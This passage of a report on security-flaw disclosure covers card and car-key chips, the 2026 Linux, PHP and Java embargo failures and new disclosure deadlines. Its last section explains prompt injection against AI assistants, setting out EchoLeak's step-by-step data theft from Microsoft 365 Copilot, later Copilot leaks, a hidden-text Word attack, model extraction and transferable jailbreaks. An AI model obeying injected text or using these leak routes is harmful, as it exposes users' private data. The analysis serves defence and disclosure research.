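A **recall** removes the flaw fastest. It suits a ministry that can call in a few thousand staff passes, but a transport operator can't contact people who carry anonymous travel cards. Car makers can usually trace owners and already recall cars for safety faults, but they would have to supply new keys and often matching new parts inside the car. Verdult and colleagues put the extra cost of a better chip at no more than a dollar, compared with a price of more than $50,000 for an expensive car, but that figure is for cars not yet built.

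**Replacement over the product's life** costs much less but leaves the flaw in use for years. The faster products are replaced, the more a delay in publication can achieve. If a travel card lasts five years and the operator starts replacing cards immediately, a two-year delay lets it replace about two fifths of them. For cars that last fifteen years, the same delay covers about two fifteenths. On this reasoning, NXP had a better case for two years of silence than Volkswagen did, provided that it and its customers used the time to replace cards. Replacement also fails if readers still accept old cards, since an attacker can keep using one.

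The Radboud group's public statement in March 2008 warned of the flaw without giving details, which gave building owners seven months to act before the paper appeared. With such a warning, owners have to take the danger on trust, as administrators did during Kaminsky's month of silence about DNS, and a vendor can dispute a claim that nobody else can check. Skilled attackers also learn from the warning where to look. The Megamos injunction had a similar effect, because news of the case revealed that the chip had a serious weakness but gave drivers little practical help.

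**Compensating controls** add protection around a device without changing it. A transport operator can compare each card's balance with its central records and block cards that don't match. These controls work best where one organisation runs the whole system, and the customer pays for them instead of the company that sold the flawed product.

In a recent example, attackers forced the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets into defrost in October 2026. In November the security firm VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, one of four controller families that the French government's response team had named as compromised. Hackaday reports that each flaw gives an attacker full control. One is a master password built into the product. As with a secret cipher, a person who extracts it from one unit can use it on others.

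If no update is available, a shop can't discard its refrigeration overnight, but it can disconnect the controller from the internet, allow access only from a separate internal network, and fit a temperature alarm that works independently. Keeping the flaws secret would have done little to protect these shops, because attackers had already compromised this type of controller. A shop manager needs to know which models are affected and how to isolate them, but needs much less detail about how each flaw works.

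Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend for these chips than for software, because attackers have no patch to study. The case is stronger if the maker is already replacing the product. But others may find the flaw anyway. Two research groups studied the Mifare Classic within months of each other, and the Megamos algorithm was inside a product that anyone could buy. Secrecy also lets the maker keep selling the flawed chip. Verdult points out that many of the weaknesses he studied were plain design mistakes, exploitable from the day the products went on sale, so each further year of sales adds devices that someone will eventually have to replace.

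## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: Linux embargoes and deadlines in 2026

Linux developers can usually repair a flaw within days, but they write the repair in public, where an attacker can study it before users can install it. This risk did not arise with travel cards and car keys, which had no patch. In April and May 2026, two serious Linux kernel flaws, known as Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public while most Linux users were still unprotected. Both let anyone who could run an ordinary program on a computer, such as one customer of a shared server, take full control of the computer.

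Developers argued about both cases on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open source software. Some concluded that AI had made embargoes pointless. By November, Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic had announced much shorter disclosure deadlines.

### A repair that nobody passed on

Most people get Linux from a distribution such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat, which takes the kernel developers' code, tests it and packages it with other software. A kernel fix protects these users only once their distribution ships it.

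Security researcher Taeyang Lee discovered Copy Fail in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. His team, Xint, sells an AI tool that searches code for flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the search took one hour and that a 732-byte script could exploit the flaw on nearly every Linux distribution since 2017.

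The team reported the flaw privately to the kernel's security team. Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, later asked on oss-security exactly what the report had contained, then relayed Brian Pak of Xint's answer in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026). Pak said the report had included a fully working exploit, but Xint had since learned that the kernel team does not automatically forward such details to distributions and keeps the notes attached to code changes short.

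When Xint published its exploit in late April, the distributions had not shipped the fix. In ori_b's forum thread *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, one reader called the publication extremely irresponsible but also worried that warning the distributions seemed to be the finder's job. The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using the flaw to hijack servers within days.

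Each of the two groups roughly followed its own custom, but nobody told Linux distributions such as Gentoo. In 2008 CERT/CC formally notified Gentoo of the DNS flaw a month before the patches came out, but in 2026 a Gentoo developer had to work out from social media posts what the kernel team had known.

### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail prompted Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws, and he found two. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and programs that may read a file but not change it share the same copy. In Dirty Frag, an attacker attaches part of that copy to a network packet. The kernel then decrypts the packet without first duplicating the data, which overwrites the shared copy. If the file is the list of user accounts, the attacker can become the administrator. The version on disk stays the same, so tools that check files for tampering don't detect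 the change.

One flaw was in the kernel's support for ESP, which encrypts traffic on some private networks, and the other was in RxRPC, which a distributed file system uses. The dates below come mainly from a reconstruction in *Dirty Frag*, by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat of the security firm Reconix.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately to the kernel security team and posts a patch on netdev, the public mailing list for networking code |
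| 30 April | Kim does the same for the ESP flaw; nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen reports that flaw too |
| 4 May | Chen posts a different patch for the ESP flaw, which developers later adopt |
| 5–7 May | Chen's approach enters the public networking code (Kim dates the change 5 May, Reconix its merging 7 May) |
| 7 May | Kim tells the distributions' private mailing list and agrees a five-day embargo; an outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw; Kim publishes everything |
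| 8 May | Stable kernel releases fix the ESP flaw |

The patches were therefore public for about a week before the distributions got a private warning. According to Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, Kim followed the usual kernel procedure, in which the finder waits for developers to accept a patch before telling the distributions.

Accounts differ on how the embargo ended. The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* quotes Kim as saying "an unrelated third party independently published the exploit", while The Decoder writes that third parties had independently discovered the same class of flaw.

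The mailing list supports a different explanation. On the evening of 7 May, a programmer who uses the name SiCk wrote to oss-security about his own published exploit (SiCk, 2026, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). He explained that the developer Brad Spengler had publicly remarked that a new change to the networking code resembled Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, recognised the flaw it repaired and wrote an exploit. He had no contact with anyone under the embargo, did not know that Kim planned to publish on 12 May, and apologised to him. James (2026) replied in the same thread that it was important to correct the record, and that the episode showed how quickly people were going from fixes to exploits.

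The account is SiCk's own, but it fits the dates. He claimed only that "at least one" of the public exploits came from the fix, so someone else could have found the flaw another way. On the available evidence, someone probably read the public fix, which would explain what happened without a leak from the distributions or a fresh discovery. Kim's word "independently" can be true in the sense that the publisher had no connection to him. Chen's report, which arrived before the embargo began, is the clearer case of a second discovery.

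Kim and the distributions had agreed that he would release his full account if an outsider published an exploit. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat defend this rule, arguing that administrators are better off with one reliable description than with partial details of a leaked attack. AlmaLinux had a patched kernel ready the same day, but Ubuntu, Red Hat, Debian and others were still working on theirs. Greg KH, who manages the stable kernel releases, confirmed in *Dirty Frag* (2026) on 8 May that no released kernel fixed the RxRPC flaw. Users could disable the affected parts of the kernel, but this would break some private network connections. Those who had applied a similar workaround for Copy Fail were still exposed. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder.

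An earlier warning to the distributions might have helped. Their private list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, so Kim could have told its members on 29 April and still kept to 12 May. The members could then have tested packages while the networking developers argued over the patch.

On 13 May a group called V12 published an exploit named Fragnesia. Kim concluded that the Dirty Frag fix had accidentally made this exploit possible, which would mean that kernels were vulnerable to it for only about nine days. V12 claimed on its page that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did. Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, pointed out the contradiction and asked which was right. He also objected that V12 had apparently posted the code without warning the kernel team or the distributions. He accepted that embargoes were becoming much less useful, but could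 not abide people rushing out exploits to promote an AI service.

Another variant, DirtyClone, followed. Peles (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-43503* that Kim and the firm JFrog found the underlying flaw independently, and warns that a kernel needs the whole sequence of fixes to be safe.

### Fixing quietly in public

Kernel developers have long fixed security flaws in public while saying little about why the changes matter. Members of the private security list know the danger, while everyone else sees one fix among the thousands in each kernel release. This approach is fast and lets the people who know the code check the fix.

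The habit works only if few outsiders look closely. Even before AI, it revealed information about flaws, because reviewers can't judge a fix without knowing what it fixes. In the Dirty Frag discussion on netdev, participants named the vulnerable functions and described the missing copying step. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat think anyone who follows kernel security could have worked out the flaw from this in hours.

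AI removes most of the remaining protection because it reduces the effort of reviewing code changes. A person looking for disguised security fixes has to pick a few changes to study, but a language model can examine every change as it appears and flag the suspicious ones. Keeping the note on a change short does little to hide a fix from a model that can read the code itself. An attacker can also tolerate many false alarms, since each wastes only a little computing time.

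Dirty Frag isn't evidence of this, because SiCk didn't mention using AI and Spengler had already singled out the change for him. There is better evidence for the next step, turning a patch into an exploit. The Decoder describes an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, who used a language model to help write a working exploit from the published patches for React, a popular framework for building websites. This took him 30 minutes and used to take experienced people days. It is only one case, and Anand is an expert, but Project Zero now treats the time from patch to attack as zero, which it calls a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave.

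Maintainers drew different lessons. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an oss-security thread that began the week Copy Fail came out, Tarreau (2026) says that embargoes now work against security because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He removes unneeded detail from the notes on his changes, then merges the changes and releases them at once. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argues that coordinated fixes matter more than before, because if anyone can turn a patch into an attack, every supplier needs to ship the patch at the same time.

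Tarreau's approach suits a program that people install directly from its maintainers. It is riskier for code that reaches users through dozens of distributions, because the first release exposes everyone who has to wait for a later one. Bagnall said that some of his colleagues seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades to one large system, while their workstations update smaller programs automatically. He doubted that all these projects should follow the same procedure.

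### The chance of a second finder

Tarreau's complaint rests on rediscovery, and simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that someone else finds a share *r* of flaws within a period of T₀ days. The chance that nobody finds a given flaw in that period is 1 − *r*. An embargo of T days contains T/T₀ such periods, so the chance that somebody finds the flaw during the embargo is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(T/T₀).

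The research institute RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of secret flaws in a year. The right-hand column below uses a much higher rate of one third every 90 days.

| Length of embargo | At 5.7% a year | At one third per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 33.3% |

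At RAND's rate, a finder who kept quiet for 90 days ran a 1.4% risk. At the assumed rate, a 30-day embargo is almost nine times as risky, and the embargo would have to end after about three days to keep the risk at 1.4%.

Nobody has measured the one-third rate. The figure resembles Bagnall's estimate that finders report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once, but he gave no time period. If those repeats are spread over a year or more, the real rate is far lower. In the same thread, Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes on them ended. In an extreme case in April, Anand told an online shop about a flaw that let customers pay nothing and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

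The formula also assumes that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day and for every flaw. Anand quotes an employee who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of near-identical ones within days of the first. If that pattern holds generally, shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 helps less than the table suggests. For example, if other people found a third of flaws within a week and never found the rest, a 30-day embargo and a 90-day embargo would carry the same risk of rediscovery.

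### Honest duplicates and silent attackers

Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the oss-security thread that a count of duplicate reports leaves out attackers, the people an embargo is meant to keep from learning of a flaw, because they don't report what they find. If the second person to find a flaw with the same tool is honest, the maintainer receives a duplicate report, but if not, an attack comes while the maintainer is still keeping the flaw secret. He concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a publicly available language model as already public, refuse an embargo and fix it openly.

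The number of duplicate reports could understate or overstate the danger. Honest finders concentrate on the same famous projects, often with the same tools, because they want credit or a bounty. They also report flaws that would be little use in an attack. An attacker may care about one obscure product that no honest finder has looked at. Reports can also share a starting point. Kim looked for related flaws because of Copy Fail, and others probably did too. But attackers have plenty of reason to use the same methods. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's threat researchers on 16 November described an exposed server that hosted an attacker's system for researching flaws and turning them into weapons.

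ROI AI, a company that sells AI services, was the main opponent in the thread. It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and had not heard that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers no longer reply to AI-generated reports, and said he suspected he was arguing with a machine promoting a product.

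ROI AI's point about attackers still holds. An embargo adds paperwork and protects little if a repair takes two days. But if the repair takes three months, working in public reveals the flaw to anyone paying attention during that time. Keeping it secret exposes users only if someone else finds it, which happens a third of the time even at the pessimistic rate. Bachmeyer's rule therefore makes most sense for quick repairs. He would reply that secrecy slows the work, which is true of some projects, but secrecy is unlikely to account for months of delay.

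Other maintainers were coming to share his view. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed others in the thread to statements by the developers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers, who seemed to agree that flaws found by AI should be treated as easy for others to find. One of the three servers was BIND, whose developers had helped keep Kaminsky's flaw secret for fourteen weeks in 2008.

### PHP2Shell and Java4Shell

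In October and November, two more embargoes failed because news of the flaws got out. The Californian security startup Calif had used OpenAI's models to find serious flaws, first in PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, and then in Java. The flaws in either language could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

The PHP flaws became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP team gave its patches to Linux distributions in advance, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and several security firms also knew about the flaws. On 20 October, a user called petecooper posted the CVE identifiers, the affected versions and a release date of 22 October on the forum Hacker News, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The PHP team then told everyone to prepare for a release on 21 October.

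Accounts disagree on whether that was the original date. Infosecurity Magazine treats it as the planned date, but Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* says the release came a day early. Hacktron's version is more likely, because the head of watchTowr, one of the firms that knew, told reporters on the day of the leak that the embargo had been due to end on Thursday the 22nd (TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact*).

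The head of the software company Chainguard published packages containing the patches a few hours before their release. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports that attempted attacks grew from a few hundred to millions within hours of the release. Some European government, health and education sites had shut down to wait for the patch, according to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes*. Very few of the attacks succeeded, probably because an attacker has to know where a PHP server's code is in memory, and servers place it at unpredictable positions.

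Hacktron's timeline also lists an attempted attack that Amazon's cloud business recorded on 17 October, three days before the Hacker News post. Someone under the embargo may have talked earlier, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently. In either case, someone outside the embargo knew about the flaw before the post.

Better secrecy would not have helped many of the people at risk. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The PHP team published source code patches for some of these, but Hacktron lists no official fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3. The maintainers had known about the underlying fault for two years but had not thought it urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. The project has one full-time employee and 14 part-time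 contractors.

The Java flaw, Java4Shell, came a month later. ITPro's *Java4Shell* reports that Calif's Quang Luong found it in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in AI fees. The fault was in a routine that decodes text into binary data. On some recent processors, a malformed message made it write past the end of its allotted memory.

Calif gave Google, Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) early warning of the Java flaw, according to a New York Times report cited in Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). Intel, by contrast, had told no government agency about Meltdown before the news broke. On 17 November Calif announced that the flaw had leaked and that the company would publish early. Oracle and the OpenJDK project,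 which maintains the open source version of Java, released fixes that afternoon, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Nobody had reported an attack by the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* notes that each Java supplier would ship the fix on its own schedule. Calif withheld its exploits for specific products, and its chief executive expected some systems to stay unpatched for five to ten years.

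Both leaks did less damage to their embargoes than the Dirty Frag leak did, because the patches were nearly ready and PHP and Oracle could respond within about a day. In Dirty Frag's case, most distributions had only just learned of the problem when SiCk published.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero had already changed its policy in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. CyberScoop reports that Project Zero's head, Tim Willis, wanted to shorten the delay between a component's maker having a fix and other companies adding it to their products. The printer maker in the image library example would at least learn that a fix was coming.

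Attackers can also use these notices to decide where to look. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, for example, lists reports to Apple on 30 October 2026 about its image-handling software. Such an entry was a weak clue in 2025, but it is more useful when a researcher can find a flaw in Java in an hour, although attackers already had reason to search Apple's image code.

The larger change came on 13 November 2026, with a new Project Zero rule called "Full X". Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* explains that the team will publish details a set number of days after reporting a bug, whatever the vendor has done. The period is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

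Project Zero already published flaws that were still unfixed at the deadline. It has now dropped the 14-day grace period and the 30 days of silence after a timely patch. In two examples from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, patches on days 47 and 83 led to publication on days 77 and 113. Under Full 90, both flaws become public on day 90. Users of the first product then have 43 days to install the patch before publication and users of the second have seven, compared with 30 for both under the old rule. The new rule therefore rewards early repairs, as the team's 2020 trial did.

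Losing the grace period matters more for slow vendors. Vendors fixed about 12% of the flaws in Project Zero's 2015–2025 count during the grace period. If they had worked at the same speed under Full 90, all of those flaws would have become public before they were patched.

The team had three reasons. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today is a much higher immediate risk than one reported last year, because attackers find and exploit flaws faster and several people are more likely to find the same flaw. She also argued that waiting a month after a patch gives a false sense of secrecy. Finally, the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each one.

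Anthropic followed on 16 November with a shorter deadline that takes effect sooner. From 1 January 2027, when its Claude models find a flaw, the company aims to publish it after 30 days if it is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is earlier. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and a 7-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It gave much the same reasons as Project Zero. The company no longer believes the two assumptions behind its old 90-day deadline, that people write fixes at human speed and that rediscovery is unlikely.

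The two policies differ on whether withholding details after a patch helps. Project Zero's argument is strong for skilled attackers, who will study the patch anyway. Anthropic's 30 days may still help against less capable attackers, who would otherwise copy a published method. Bagnall had this group in mind when he worried about simultaneous patching. If AI can write the exploit from the patch for anyone who asks, fewer attackers will need a published method, and Project Zero's argument will grow stronger over time.

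They also treat severity differently. Project Zero says severity should not set the date because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. This seems incomplete, because a maintainer with ten reports and time to fix three should fix the flaws with the greatest likely harm, which depends on both severity and the chance of discovery. Attackers presumably also search hardest for the flaws that are most useful to them.

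When Project Zero consulted vendors, they raised this problem of priorities, warning that strict deadlines could make them fix the flaws it reported before worse ones reported by others. They also feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and said that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. It conceded that keeping a flaw secret still has some short-term value, though less than before. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys called the vendors' objection fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline. His answer does not solve the problem of priorities, because Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline even though attackers may exploit some sooner than others.

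Volunteers have less room to speed up than large companies. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports a warning from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins that maintainers would burn out and give up. The number of flaws reaching them had already more than doubled in a year. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

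That is impressive, though the volunteers may have put Project Zero's reports ahead of others, as some vendors do. Anthropic's experience was less encouraging, since some of its high- and critical-severity reports had already passed the old 90-day deadline when it announced the 30-day one. It gave the maintainers of those projects another 30 days. It has also promised to agree on a pace with any project before sending many reports, and to include a suggested fix where it can. A suggested fix saves the most work when the maintainer can trust it, but in the case of Fragnesia, even a fix that kernel developers had reviewed apparently introduced a new vulnerability.

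Both policies allow for slower repairs. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require changing a technical standard. Project Zero may still give hardware extra time, as it did for Meltdown and Spectre. It also wants every vendor to have a plan for when a serious flaw is about to become public without a patch, such as temporarily disabling the affected code.

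## Prompt injection: reporting flaws in AI models

The developers of Linux, PHP and Java could repair each of their flaws by changing code, then check that the attack no longer worked. Flaws in AI models are harder to isolate, because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns its behaviour from vast amounts of text. Its developer can influence that behaviour but can't edit it line by line. One of the best-documented flaws is prompt injection, in which text that a model was only meant to read changes what it does. Vendors have blocked many of these attacks without preventing new ones.

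### How a document can act as a command

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a stream of text. Suppose a recruiter asks an AI assistant to score job applications. The software joins the recruiter's request and a candidate's CV into one stream and passes it to the model. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve them, the model may follow the instruction, because nothing in the stream reliably separates the recruiter's words from the candidate's.

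Engineers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant and only writes instructions where it will later read them. Microsoft (2025) notes that the attacker can hide the instructions from people, for instance in white text on a white page, and that even a plain text file can contain them.

Prompt injection does limited damage if the model can only write a summary. It is more dangerous when a system can read private data, read text from strangers, and send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". An office assistant that reads email can usually do all three.

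### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several defences in turn:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
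2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot looks for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter misses one way of writing them.
4. The address is labelled as an image, so the employee's software tries to load it automatically. The request would carry the details to the attacker's server.
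5. Copilot's web page loads images only from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams service is on the approved list and will fetch other addresses on request, so it passes the details on.

The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research on 11 June 2025.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that the five months Microsoft took were "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams and explain it to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft tried a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May, so the five months probably run to publication.

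Every customer received the fix at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft knew of no attacks. EchoLeak went better on both points than most of the software cases in this report.

Microsoft told Fortune only that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral give more detail, some of it second-hand. Copilot began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. The patches also reportedly added an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. These changes block the routes the attack used, but the model still processes trusted and untrusted text together, which Gruss called the basic design flaw.

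Microsoft openly accepts this limit. Its engineers assume some injections will succeed and try to design products so that these do no harm. But data can leave Copilot by many routes. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which Copilot hid data in a link the user had to click for the data to get out. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which sent data out through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The Next Web explains that a security rule that treated Bing as trusted would let the request pass.

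In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more leaks. Like EchoLeak, they began with an email and needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code got around a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched all three leaks between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

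Coordinated disclosure therefore seems to have worked for each leak, but the attack method still worked afterward, as it did with Spectre. Aim had held back its research until Microsoft finished its fix, hoping that publication would then alert other vendors. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, so anyone looking for another leak had plenty of examples.

### Model extraction, a flaw with a clearer remedy

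Some flaws in AI systems do suit the usual procedure. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that paying customers could use the public interface to copy the last layer of several commercial models, a detail that companies keep secret.

The attack relied on some simple algebra. Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It does this by multiplying a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a fixed table of numbers, *W*, which is the last layer:

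*z* = *Wh*

Here *z* is the full list of scores. One of OpenAI's older models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but *d* was only 2,048, so each list of 50,000 scores was a mixture of the same 2,048 underlying patterns. The researchers collected more than 2,048 lists and counted how many were independent of each other. The count stopped at 2,048, which revealed the model's internal width. They also recovered *W* from the same lists, except that its columns were mixed together in an unknown way.

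Researchers copied the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that copying GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000. The rest of each model remained secret. OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which should have prevented the copying, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers raised different tokens' scores in turn until each token had appeared among the most likely, then subtracted the increase to recover the original scores.

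The researchers reported the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several others that a variant might affect. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting its models' layers, and deleted the data after OpenAI helped confirm the results. They published in March 2024, after OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces. OpenAI's customers could still raise a token's score, but this no longer affected the probabilities they saw.

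The change didn't rule out slower and more expensive versions of the attack. Still, the companies knew which combination of features caused the leak, could remove that combination without retraining a model, and could test the fix by sending the same queries again. Few customers are likely to have wanted the combination back. Microsoft could similarly disable a particular type of link in Copilot, but it couldn't stop Copilot from reading email without removing much of the product's value.

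### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a pessimistic view of prompt injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C warned security professionals against comparing the two. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

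David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to give some text priority, or mark outside text as data, but these measures try to impose a distinction that the model lacks. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He advised developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

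He was especially doubtful about filters that look for known attacks, since an attacker can always find another wording. Microsoft's public contest to attack an email assistant gives some idea of the variety. More than 800 people took part, and the published collection holds over 370,000 prompts.

A case from 2026 supports him. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot halve the financial figures in a report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new report, so the next report drafted from that one came out wrong too. Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In early April a new version of Copilot blocked his original wording, but different wording worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5.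 By the next day he had the attack working again, on the still newer GPT-5.6.

Måløy published on 28 July, after 144 days, while the attack still worked. He described the method so that organisations could at least take precautions, but withheld the exact wording. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) lists his advice, which includes checking outside documents before a drafting session and Copilot's output afterwards. He said customers could not fully solve the problem themselves. His decision seems reasonable, since waiting longer offered no clear prospect of a repair. Withholding the wording probably stops only people who would copy it, because he needed very little time to find new wording himself.

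The best evidence on the other side is a system design called CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built in 2025. It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. The other reads emails and documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before sending anything out. An email can corrupt the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

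This work hardly contradicts David C, who cites it with approval, but it does show that a developer can rule out some harms completely if users accept an assistant that does less. A rule of this kind could have stopped EchoLeak from sending data out. It would do less against Måløy's attack, in which the user asked for a report and received one with the wrong numbers. The NCSC's pessimism has held up well for the models themselves, but whether it holds for the systems around them depends on how much convenience customers will give up.

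### Where the usual procedure fits badly

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that applying security practice to AI "assumes transferability that may not hold", because AI systems behave partly by chance and people use them in complex social settings.

Reports and fixes are hard to confirm because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Suppose an attack works once in 20 attempts and the vendor tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the vendor may close a valid report. After a fix, the vendor has to run the attack about 300 times without a success to be 95% confident that it now works less than 1% of the time, and this tests only one wording. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would expect about ten to work.

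The model may also change between the report and the test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers need to know which version of a model the finder used, through which product, and where the finder was. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or an open text box for the other details.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. Any text in a prompt is meant to influence the answer, so showing that it does is not enough to establish a flaw. Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. Google's reward programme divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" much more broadly, as any conditions that allow a system to violate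 an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That definition covers a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but people will disagree about what an implicit policy requires.

The CVE catalogue reflects the narrower view. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Måløy's finding about Copilot in Outlook received identifiers. The Hacker News could find none for his Word attack, although Microsoft had confirmed the behaviour. There is even less reason to assign one when a hiring model marks down women, since nobody has broken into anything. Companies that rely on the catalogue to learn about faults in the products they use will miss such cases.

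Many flaws also affect several companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to develop text that made those models ignore their safety training, and found that the same text often worked on commercial chatbots from competing companies. Someone who finds such a flaw has to contact each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models might have the same weakness. Linux distributions, by contrast, had a private mailing list that someone could have used to warn them about Copy Fail, though nobody did.

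Some developers release models with **open weights**, which means anyone can download the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The developer can release a better version, but it can't change or recall the copies that people already have. Many users will also have trained their copies further for their own purposes, and fixing the original doesn't fix those copies.

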